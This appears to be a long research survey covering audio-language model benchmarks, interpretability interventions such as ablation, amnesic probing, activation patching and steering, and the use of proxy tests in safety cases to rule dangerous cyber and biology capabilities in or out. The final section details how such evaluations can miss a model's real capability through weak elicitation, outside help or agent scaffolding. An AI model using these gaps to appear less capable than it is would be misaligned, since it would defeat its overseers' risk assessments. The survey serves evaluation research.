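Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison also lists the scores of published audio models, including DeSTA2.5-Audio. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built that model on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight backbones on AKB-2000. They used a similar method but ten times as many training examples, about five million. The model scores 66.0% on MMAU, almost level with the best of the eight.

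Adding this one model to the plot fills most of the empty corner. The ceiling now starts at 66.0%, and the effect size falls from 0.42 to 0.04. The correlation falls less, from 0.75 to 0.47. On MMAR, where DeSTA2.5-Audio scores 50.8%, the effect size drops from 0.36 to 0.15.

This model had more training data, which plausibly explains its score. Other developers could also train on more data, so it would be a mistake to discard the model as an exception, as someone using the looser reading of necessity might. Llama-3.1-8B's weights stayed frozen during the extra training, so it would still score 68.10% on the written test. The apparent ceiling therefore held only for one training recipe. For audio-language models in general, a high AKB-2000 score is not necessary for a high MMAU score.

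The size of this counterexample is uncertain, however, because the 2025 paper reports an MMAU score of 57.5% for DeSTA2.5-Audio, not 66.0%. Changes to the benchmark may explain the difference. According to the *MMAU* repository, its developers revised about a quarter of the questions and answers in May 2025. The 2026 study also used GPT-4o to judge the answers, which may have made the scoring more lenient.

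In Lu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.4% with 500,000 examples and 57.5% with five million, a gain of only 3.1 points. If the extra data added no more than that in the 2026 comparison, DeSTA2.5-Audio would score about 59.5% and the ceiling would still hold. The 2025 figures do support a weaker version of the counterexample. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.3% with 500,000 examples, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B with five million, so more data made up for the weaker backbone.

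### Why the text scores predict audio scores

Lu and colleagues attribute the correlation to knowledge about sound that the language models learned from text. But AKB-2000 seems to largely measure general ability, since the models that scored higher overall in their results tended to score higher in every category. A generally better language model might do better on audio questions even without special knowledge of sound.

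A model that does well on text-only benchmarks might also do better on audio benchmarks because some of the questions don't require listening. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received only Whisper's transcripts, it still answered 52.6% of MMAU's questions about sounds and 53.6% of those about music. A transcript contains little about either, so the wording of the questions and answer options probably helped. DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering* describes a challenge that uses some questions from MMAU and MMAR but excludes those with statistical shortcuts in the text. Repeating the comparison on filtered questions would show how much of the correlation depends on such shortcuts.

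The training method adds another route, because each backbone writes its own training answers. A better language model may write better answers, which would teach the connector more. The 2025 experiments offer some evidence against this. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, its MMAU score fell from 54.4% to 52.0%. However, the larger model's style may have made its answers harder to learn from and so hidden a benefit from their content.

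The correlation between scores from descriptions and scores with audio was 0.81 for speech, which made up the largest share of the training recordings, and weaker for music and other sounds. Lu and colleagues suggest that with too little training data, the audio side limits the model and differences between backbones matter less.

### Rhyme and stress

The 12 open-weight models did worst on questions about how words sound, averaging 48.7% on rhyme and 49.1% on syllables and stress. Many couldn't identify "cat" and "hat" as a rhyme or pick out the homophones in a list. Lu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of training on text, because a model trained without speech audio can't connect "flour" with "flower".

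The scores don't show that the limit is fundamental, because some language models have learned much more than others without an audio encoder. In the phonetics category, Llama-2-7B scored 39% and Phi-4-14B scored 79%. Text can also contain the necessary information, for example in a pronouncing dictionary, and Lu and colleagues recommend adding such material to the training data.

An audio encoder could supply some of the pronunciation information that a text-only model lacks. If a recording contains both words, the rhyme is audible, and the model may not need to know beforehand how the words are pronounced. A low score on written rhyme questions would then be no reason to rule out success on spoken ones. But if someone says "orange" and asks for a rhyme, the recording doesn't contain any candidate words, so the model must already know how they sound.

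The evidence so far on whether encoders do this is discouraging. DeSTA2.5-Audio was tested on a benchmark of 180 audio tasks that includes a baseline in which a language model receives only a transcript. On the tasks about phonetics and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), DeSTA2.5-Audio did slightly worse than the baseline, even though it had access to the sound. Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a lack of suitable training data. If they are right, this too is a limitation of one training recipe.

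A direct test would be to record the AKB-2000 questions about rhyme and stress and put them to the eight audio models. If a backbone failed the written questions but its audio version passed the spoken ones, knowing the answer from text would not be necessary to answer the spoken questions. The 2026 study tested the audio models only on MMAU and MMAR.

### Varying the text that a model learns from

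The eight backbones differ in many ways, including size and training data, so we can't tell from their scores which difference matters. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled study on images in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They pre-trained their own language models on text, gave each one the same vision encoder and image training, and tested them on 16 visual benchmarks.

In one series they varied model size from 340 million to 13 billion parameters and the amount of web text from zero to 100 billion tokens. More of either generally improved visual performance, but not evenly. Reading text and charts in images depended much more on model size than on the amount of web text. On tasks such as counting and spatial understanding, the largest models gained the most from extra web text, while small ones soon stopped improving.

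In another series they trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as law, code or literature. The best models on the counting and spatial tasks, all scoring above 42%, were trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or on descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about art and food. In further experiments with mixtures, a small amount of visual description was important but adding more soon stopped helping, whereas the benefit of reasoning text kept growing. Perception depended less on any particular kind of text and more on the vision encoder and the image training.

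Han and colleagues changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same, so they can conclude that the text caused the differences. Lu and colleagues can't draw the same conclusion about knowledge of sound. Han and colleagues used only one random seed, however, so small differences between sources may be due to chance. Their results also don't show that a particular kind of text is necessary, even if it caused an improvement. For example, no 3-billion-parameter model trained only on legal text did as well, but a larger one still could, or more training on images could make up the difference.

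### Choosing a backbone and setting a limit

A text score can help a developer choose a backbone even if a high score isn't necessary for good audio performance. The score only has to improve the choice on average, as long as a mistake means losing just a few points or doing another round of training. By this standard AKB-2000 is useful, but mainly for eliminating weak candidates. The five backbones that score above 78% on it average 63.7% on MMAU with audio, compared with 58.1% for the other three.

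Among those five, the text score has almost no correlation with the MMAU score (−0.04). A developer who picked the top scorer on AKB-2000, Phi-4-14B, would get 61.1% on MMAU, slightly less than the average of all eight. The same choice would work well on MMAR, scoring 52.5% against a best of 53.0%. A sensible approach is to use AKB-2000 to make a shortlist and then train each shortlisted model on a small amount of audio. The developer should also plan to use a similar recipe for the final model, since the ranking may change with ten times the data.

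A claim that no audio model built on a certain backbone can exceed a certain score has to cover recipes that weren't tried in the study. It therefore needs an argument for why the missing knowledge can't reach the model in another way. CLIP's architecture provides such an argument for its pooled embeddings, but there is no comparable argument for AKB-2000, because the audio encoder is another source of information about sound.

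Researchers who suspect a bound can look for counterexamples where they are most likely to be. Dul points out that failures can't refute a claim of necessity, so it is more efficient to start from the successes and check whether they all meet the condition. For audio models, researchers can test the backbones of the best published systems on AKB-2000. They can also give the weakest backbones the best encoder and the most training data available, instead of the same modest recipe as the rest.

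## Testing necessity and sufficiency by intervening inside a model

A probe can show that a model's internal states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal states and observe the effect on the output. They call a component, such as a layer or a direction in activation space, *causally necessary* for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and *causally sufficient* if restoring or inserting it produces the behaviour.

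The claim that a probe is necessary for a capability applies to every capable model, whereas causal necessity applies to one trained model and the inputs the researchers tried. The two are connected because disabling a probed layer is one way to check whether the model can bypass it.

### Removing a component or a property

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to measure how much worse the model does. A large drop supports the claim that the component is necessary, but doesn't show what the model needed it for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". The model's internal states record that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and which landmark it mentions. Ablating a component could disrupt any of these.

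*Amnesic probing* removes a single property instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. They then deleted whatever the classifier relied on. For a direction w of length 1, this replaces each vector h with

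h − (w·h)w,

which has no component along w. They trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered vectors. Its normal accuracy was 94%, because in this test the input still contained the target word.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after removing as many random directions (%) |
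|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well from BERT's final vectors, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result shows only that BERT doesn't need them in its final vectors.

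Removing one property can damage others. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more selective methods. Mean projection deletes one direction for each label, running from the average vector of all the other labels to the average vector of that one. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use. These are their results for grammatical relations:

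| Method | Projections | Word prediction after removal (%) | After as many random projections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

Random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion under the original method, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The selective methods do give such evidence, but the effect is 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 85. All three methods remove only information that linear classifiers can read, so BERT could still use the property in a nonlinear form even if the effect is small.

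### Activation patching in two directions

*Activation patching* replaces one of a model's internal states with the corresponding state from another input. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt). They run the model on one prompt and save its internal states, then run it on the other and overwrite one component's state with the saved version. They usually measure the effect with the *logit difference*, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Because both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, patching identifies the components that respond to which landmark is named.

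Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions:

- *Denoising* copies a clean state into the corrupted run. If the answer changes back to "Rome", the state was sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- *Noising* copies a corrupted state into the clean run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean state was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Tests for necessity and sufficiency can give different results for the same component. Suppose components A and B feed into C, which determines the output. Each is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the behaviour appears when C is 1.

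| Experiment | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising A destroys the behaviour but denoising A doesn't restore it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR circuit, denoising A restores the behaviour but noising A doesn't change it, so A is sufficient but not necessary. The same is true of B. A researcher who used only denoising would miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who used only noising would miss both in the OR circuit.

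Noising A and denoising B both leave the circuit with A corrupted and B clean. The two experiments differ only in whether the researcher compares this state with the clean run or the corrupted one, so A is necessary exactly when restoring B alone is not enough.

Denoising C restores the output in both circuits, because C's clean state already reflects the clean values of A and B. For the same reason, restoring a model's last layer always restores its answer. So a component's state can be sufficient to restore the output even if the component could not do the task by itself.

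In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They labelled a connection AND if only noising detected it, and OR if only denoising did. AND connections usually came from components with different functions, while OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are backups for each other. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss some of the backups.

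### Backups and hidden interactions

Ablation makes a component look less important than it is when other components compensate for its loss, which is known as *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 1 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 0.3.

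*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues instead that compensation occurs because a later component opposes the earlier one all the time, and deleting the earlier one ends this opposition. Suppose the earlier component adds 1 to the score and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the earlier component removes both effects, so the score again falls by 0.3. That is the component's net contribution, whereas it would contribute the full 1 if the later component were a backup that is normally idle. The ablation result is the same in both cases, so researchers also have to measure what the later component does in a normal run.

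Changing one component at a time can also miss interactions, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for some simplified models. Suppose an earlier component has the output a, which is a₀ in the clean run, and a later one computes b = ma + c from it. Let f(a, b) be one hypothesis about how the two determine the score, and let another hypothesis be

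f(a, b) + λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

If researchers patch only the later component, a stays at a₀, so the extra term is zero. If they patch only the earlier component, the later one recomputes b as ma + c, so the extra term is again zero. The two hypotheses therefore make different predictions only when researchers patch both components at once.

Kadu and colleagues tested for such an interaction in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They changed an earlier *attention head*, a unit that moves information between tokens, and measured whether this altered the effect of a later head. In the median run the effect changed by 2.6% of its typical size, so the single-head measurement was still reliable for this pair. They treat the result as exploratory.

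### Effects of unnatural states

A patch can also put a model in a state that no real input would produce, which can make a component look sufficient when it isn't. Kadu and colleagues cite earlier research in which patching part of a vector took effect through a normally dormant pathway.

In a simplified example, a model's state consists of two numbers, (u, w). The value of u is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, but later layers ignore it. The value of w is 0 for both landmarks, but if it were 1, later layers would answer "Rome". The model normally gets its answer from somewhere else. A researcher replaces only the component of the Louvre's state, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1) with the corresponding component of the Colosseum's state, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the model answers "Rome". The patched direction looks sufficient for that answer, and a probe could read the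 landmark from it, but the model doesn't use it in normal runs.

A patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model, because the difference rises whether the right answer's score goes up or the wrong answer's score goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely disrupts the model may lower that answer's score and appear to restore the right one. They recommend checking the two scores separately.

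### Steering a model towards the right count

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's internal state and measuring whether its answers change. If they do, adding that vector is sufficient to influence the model. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether vision-language models encode the right number of objects even when they give the wrong one. On pictures of one to nine objects, most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) above 80%.

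They then steered one small model, InternVL2-1B. For a picture with true count y to which the model answered z, they added a multiple of

(w_y − w_z) / |w_y − w_z|,

where w_y and w_z are the probe's weights for the two counts. On pictures whose objects varied in colour and shape, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak near 46%. On two other sets the gain was 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions didn't help, so the improvement depended on the probe's directions.

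However, El-Shangiti and colleagues used the true count to choose the direction. If a picture shows five objects and the model answers "four", they push its state towards five and away from four. This could raise accuracy even if the model encoded nothing about the number of objects, as long as its output responds to these directions. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can control the answer, but not that the model encoded the right count but didn't output it. A better test would steer each state towards the count that the probe predicts from it, instead of the true count.

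They also trained detectors to predict from the internal states when the model was wrong. When a detector predicted an error, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points, but a model can gain from such a hint without any hidden knowledge. InternVL2-1B was right on 26.5% of the pictures with varied colours and shapes, and the hints raised this by 5.3 points. It would have gained 73.5/8, or about 9 points, if it had been told of every error and had guessed at random among the other eight numbers.

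The 15.6-point gain came from a larger model, InternVL2-4B, on the same pictures, and was well above what guessing would produce. But asking that model again about *every* picture worked just as well, so the detector wasn't the source of the gain.

### Comparing shapes across two pictures

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, combined several interventions to find out why vision-language models struggle to match points across two pictures. The model must match a marked location in the first picture to one of four candidates in the second. In one version, the candidates are squiggles and the right one is an exact copy of the marked shape. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of these items correctly (chance is 25%), while a linear probe on the state from which the model produces its answer reached 64%.

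To test whether the model used what the probe had found, Zhang deleted the probe's three directions from that state, or multiplied the state's component along them by two or four. Neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Steering along the probe's directions changed at most 1.6% of the answers, no more than steering along random directions did.

As a positive control, Zhang pushed the same state towards the output direction of a different answer letter. This changed about 3% of the answers on the squiggles, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions, so the state could influence the output, but only weakly. The information that the probe found seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for the answers at that point. But deleting one probe's directions may leave other copies of the information, so amnesic probing repeats the process with new classifiers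 until none succeeds.

Zhang also looked for the components that make the comparison. The model encodes each picture separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model, through attention from the second picture to the first. Zhang selected 32 attention heads that linked matching shapes most strongly, and disrupted them in two ways. One blocked their attention to the first picture. The other spread this attention evenly over the first picture and kept the total the same. These are the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

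| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Attention spread evenly | Attention blocked | Largest drop with other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical squiggles | 41.2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 3.6 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 76.2 | 32.2 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Same part of two different objects | 46.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Spreading the heads' attention evenly reduced accuracy on the squiggles to 24%, which is about chance. The heads were therefore necessary for the model to do better than guessing on this task, but they hardly mattered for matching parts of different objects.

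Blocking had nearly the same effect on the squiggles, but it is weaker evidence. It made the internal vectors unusually long or short on 49% of the items, and accuracy fell by only 3.1 points on the rest. When Zhang spread the attention evenly, accuracy fell by 18.0 points on items with vectors of normal length, so unusual lengths can't explain that drop.

Zhang then fine-tuned the model on matching parts of different objects, making small changes to all its layers, and accuracy rose by 34.8 points. Copying only the 32 heads' attention from the trained model into the original reproduced 35% of the gain in this run, and 47% and 51% in two others. Putting the original attention back into the trained model removed only 13–17%. Zhang calls the heads sufficient but not necessary for the improvement, because other routes compensate when the heads are reset. This resembles an OR circuit, except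 that sufficiency is a matter of degree, since Zhang's criterion requires the heads to reproduce at least a quarter of the gain and to do better than five random sets of heads.

Others have also found models encoding information that they don't appear to use. According to *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), the middle layers of three vision-language models encode answers that the models don't give, but standard patching of those layers showed no causal effect. The paper found only one causal pathway, a single attention head in one of the models. It acknowledges that finer-grained patching could still reveal an effect.

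### Does the effect depend on the picture?

Even a direction that passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency may be unrelated to the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. On questions about "above" and "below", the model was right 59% of the time, but a probe read the right answer from its internal states 94% of the time. Strengthening the vertical signal raised the model's accuracy to 79%, and deleting the vertical direction lowered it to chance.

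This looks like visual knowledge that the model failed to use until the researchers helped it. Liao and colleagues then repeated the tests with a grey rectangle in place of the picture:

| Direction | Probe (%) | Model with picture (%) | Model with grey image (%) | Gain from strengthening, with picture | Gain, with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 | 3 | about 0 |
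| Above/below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 21 | 19 |
| Front/back | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | none | about 0 |

For "above" and "below", the model did equally well without the picture, and the intervention worked equally well too. It had strengthened a tendency that the model already had without the picture. Liao and colleagues describe this as a default to "above". But always answering "above" would average 50% across the "above" and "below" questions, and the model averaged 70% with the grey image. The wording of the questions must therefore have helped as well, perhaps because some objects are usually above others.

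The grey-image result shows that the model's answers didn't depend on the picture, but the probe's 94% score could still rely partly on visual information. Running the probe on states from grey images would test this.

On front/back questions, the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it must have used something in the picture, but in the wrong direction. The left/right results are a positive control, because accuracy fell to chance without the picture. A grey rectangle is an unusual input, so Liao and colleagues also tried real pictures that didn't match the questions and got the same result. They found similar patterns in 13 other models, except for one small model that was also near chance on left/right.

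### From the tested inputs to new ones

If changing the part of a model's internal state that a probe reads also changes the answer in the predicted way, this is evidence that the model uses the information the probe detected. The effect should be larger than that of random changes of the same size, and it should appear while the internal states stay within their normal range. If the capability is visual, the effect should also disappear when the picture is removed.

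Changing a model so that it can use information is weaker evidence about what the unmodified model can do. The linear map that improves CLIP's matching shows that CLIP's embeddings contain the colours of objects, but the unmodified model does not apply this map. Similarly, Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors by increasing attention to an object, which shows what the model could do with its attention changed.

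Evidence of use also applies only to the kinds of input that researchers tested. Heimersheim and Nanda stress this limit for activation patching, and the multimodal experiments illustrate it. The 32 heads that Qwen3-VL-8B needs to match squiggles contribute little when it matches parts of different objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reverses front and back in questions about the camera's perspective, but Liao and colleagues found that it uses the picture correctly to tell whether an object on a table is in front of or behind another.

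Improving a model on one task can help or harm it on others. When Zhang trained only the 32 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to match parts of different objects, the model's accuracy at finding the same point in two views of a scene rose from 78% to 93%, although the training included no such items. The same method raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on matching parts from 35% to 61%, but lowered its accuracy on squiggles from 53% to 37%. Zhang found this loss by testing the model on squiggles directly, since it could not be seen from the results on matching parts.

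## Ruling dangerous capabilities in or out with proxy tests

AI developers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so they test the model on safe parts of the task, such as answering questions about laboratory methods or finding a flaw in a practice program. If the model fails, they argue that it can't do the whole task. If it passes, they run harder tests or add safeguards.

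### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (2024) calls the reasoning from failure an *inability argument* and sets out its usual form. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies should be able to do. The developer shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use.

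*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. In its main scenario, someone without technical skills uses a model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person's score to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

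Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. A correlation isn't enough for a rule-out, though, and their test of whether a proxy is adequate is stricter. Failing it has to imply that the scenario is of no concern. That takes two conditionals:

- if the model can enable the harm, it has a certain skill;
- if it has that skill, it passes the test.

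Each conditional can fail in two ways, and all four have turned up in experiments on vision-language models.

| Premise | How it can fail | Similar case with images |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the skill | There is another way to cause the harm | ChatGPT chose most of the right captions in ARO without the pictures |
| No tool or person supplies the skill | The user or another program fills the gap | A language model made up for a weakened vision encoder |
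| The test is no harder than the skill | The model fails for a reason that doesn't matter | Exact match fails a caption over a synonym |
| The evaluators got the model's best performance | Better prompts, tools or training would have produced a pass | A T5 decoder did badly on colours that a linear probe could read |

Whether the harm requires a skill depends on how the attack works. If an attack requires both finding a new flaw and exploiting it, a model that can't do one of the two can't carry out the attack alone. But a model that can only exploit flaws is still dangerous if an attacker can use ones that others have already published. Goemans and colleagues' scenario covers finding *or* exploiting weaknesses, so a model should have to fail both sets of challenges before we rule out the capability.

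They also recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Irregular's Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. The labels barely tracked difficulty for that model, so failing an Easy challenge was weak evidence that it would fail the Hard ones.

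Outside help is a form of bypass. For example, a user can do the pipetting that a chatbot can't. A skilled attacker can also build an agent around a model by giving it tools and letting it work through many steps. Goemans and colleagues point out that this agent may be more capable than the attacker would be when chatting with the model, so they want separate tests of the agent and of people working with the model.

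Small doubts about the premises add up. If each of the four has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four are true is only 66% (0.9⁴). If any premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test wouldn't show that. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities to them as a next step.

### "Cannot rule out"

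A developer's tests can also neither rule out a capability nor establish it. OpenAI reported this for Astra before releasing it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the goal. OpenAI wrote that Astra's results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and increased its testing of safeguards and security.

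Either ability is enough, so ruling the level in takes evidence of only one, while ruling it out takes evidence against both. OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical, and according to SecurityWeek, this meant the company had to add safeguards before release. The evidence included two previously unknown flaws the model found by itself. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so that test can no longer rule anything out for Astra or a better model.

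Evaluators are running short of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound. It still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When METR assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own.

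Some developers set an *early warning threshold*, a level of performance below the dangerous one. A model should cross it before it becomes dangerous, so crossing it is meant to be necessary for the dangerous capability but not sufficient. METR could therefore consistently reach two conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

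### Written tests and laboratory work

Biology has the clearest example of a proxy that leaves out the medium in which the capability matters. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Of these, 172 require images, and some developers leave those questions out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, reports results only for the 107 text-only questions, and notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

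Language models raise people's scores on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models averaged 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than five times the 0.051 averaged by novices with only the internet. Over all the written and coding tasks, access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The paper's figure of 4.16 times as accurate seems to be a ratio of odds.

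In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site tested whether this help carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. The participants had goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

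The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded at all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A larger share of people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though a difference that large could be chance (p = 0.059). They also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

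The trial produced too few successes, five without models and four with them, to show whether models help novices. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial does rule out rates as high as 27% for novices with these models, because four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%. But it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio. Both predictions imply that models slightly more than double the success rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

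So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Given that nine people succeeded, the probability that exactly four of them had access to models is about 0.24 if models make no difference and about 0.10 if they double the odds. The likelihood ratio of a doubling to no effect is therefore about 0.4, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the trial should still give a doubling a probability of nearly 30%.

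Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best evidence in the trial against a very large effect, and it is also consistent with no effect.

How much the models helped on paper was therefore a poor guide to how much they helped in the lab, although the two studies had different participants and tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that expert-written questions contain technical terms a novice wouldn't know to use, and that novices can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if much of the difficulty lay in seeing how to do something.

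A high written score isn't sufficient for the capability, and it may not be necessary either. *Beam Model Technical Report* puts human experts' score on the text-only questions at 21.1%. If these experts are competent in the laboratory, people can do such work while failing four out of five questions. In that case, a developer that set its alarm at 50% would be requiring a higher score than people need to do the work. A model might need more of this knowledge than a person does, since knowledge is all it can contribute, but someone would have to show that.

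The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, or about models released since the summer of 2025. Conditions were easier than real life in some ways, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Later trials may have gone differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply to a critic that the company has strong biological safeguards partly "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He gave no figures there, so we can't compare those trials with Active Site's. But it would be unwise to use a null result from mid-2025 to rule out any capability in the models of late 2026.

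### Elicitation

Some participants in the laboratory trial hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, so they may have received less help than the models could give. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes an ability look missing, just as a weak decoder in a recovery probe makes information look missing.

The condition for a sound rule-out is similar too. Let E be the set of methods that the evaluators could try, A the set that an attacker could use, and s(m) the model's score with method m. The rule-out needs

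max s(m) over E ≥ max s(m) over A.

This holds if E includes everything in A. But evaluators try only some of the methods open to them and may miss the one that works, just as training a decoder may not find the best decoder.

How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort can be enough when the attacker is unskilled. For skilled attackers, they want evaluators to improve prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model until further work brings little gain and the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. Even then, a government may have better training data, such as a private collection of security flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it wouldn't be dangerous even if it did somewhat better in the real world.

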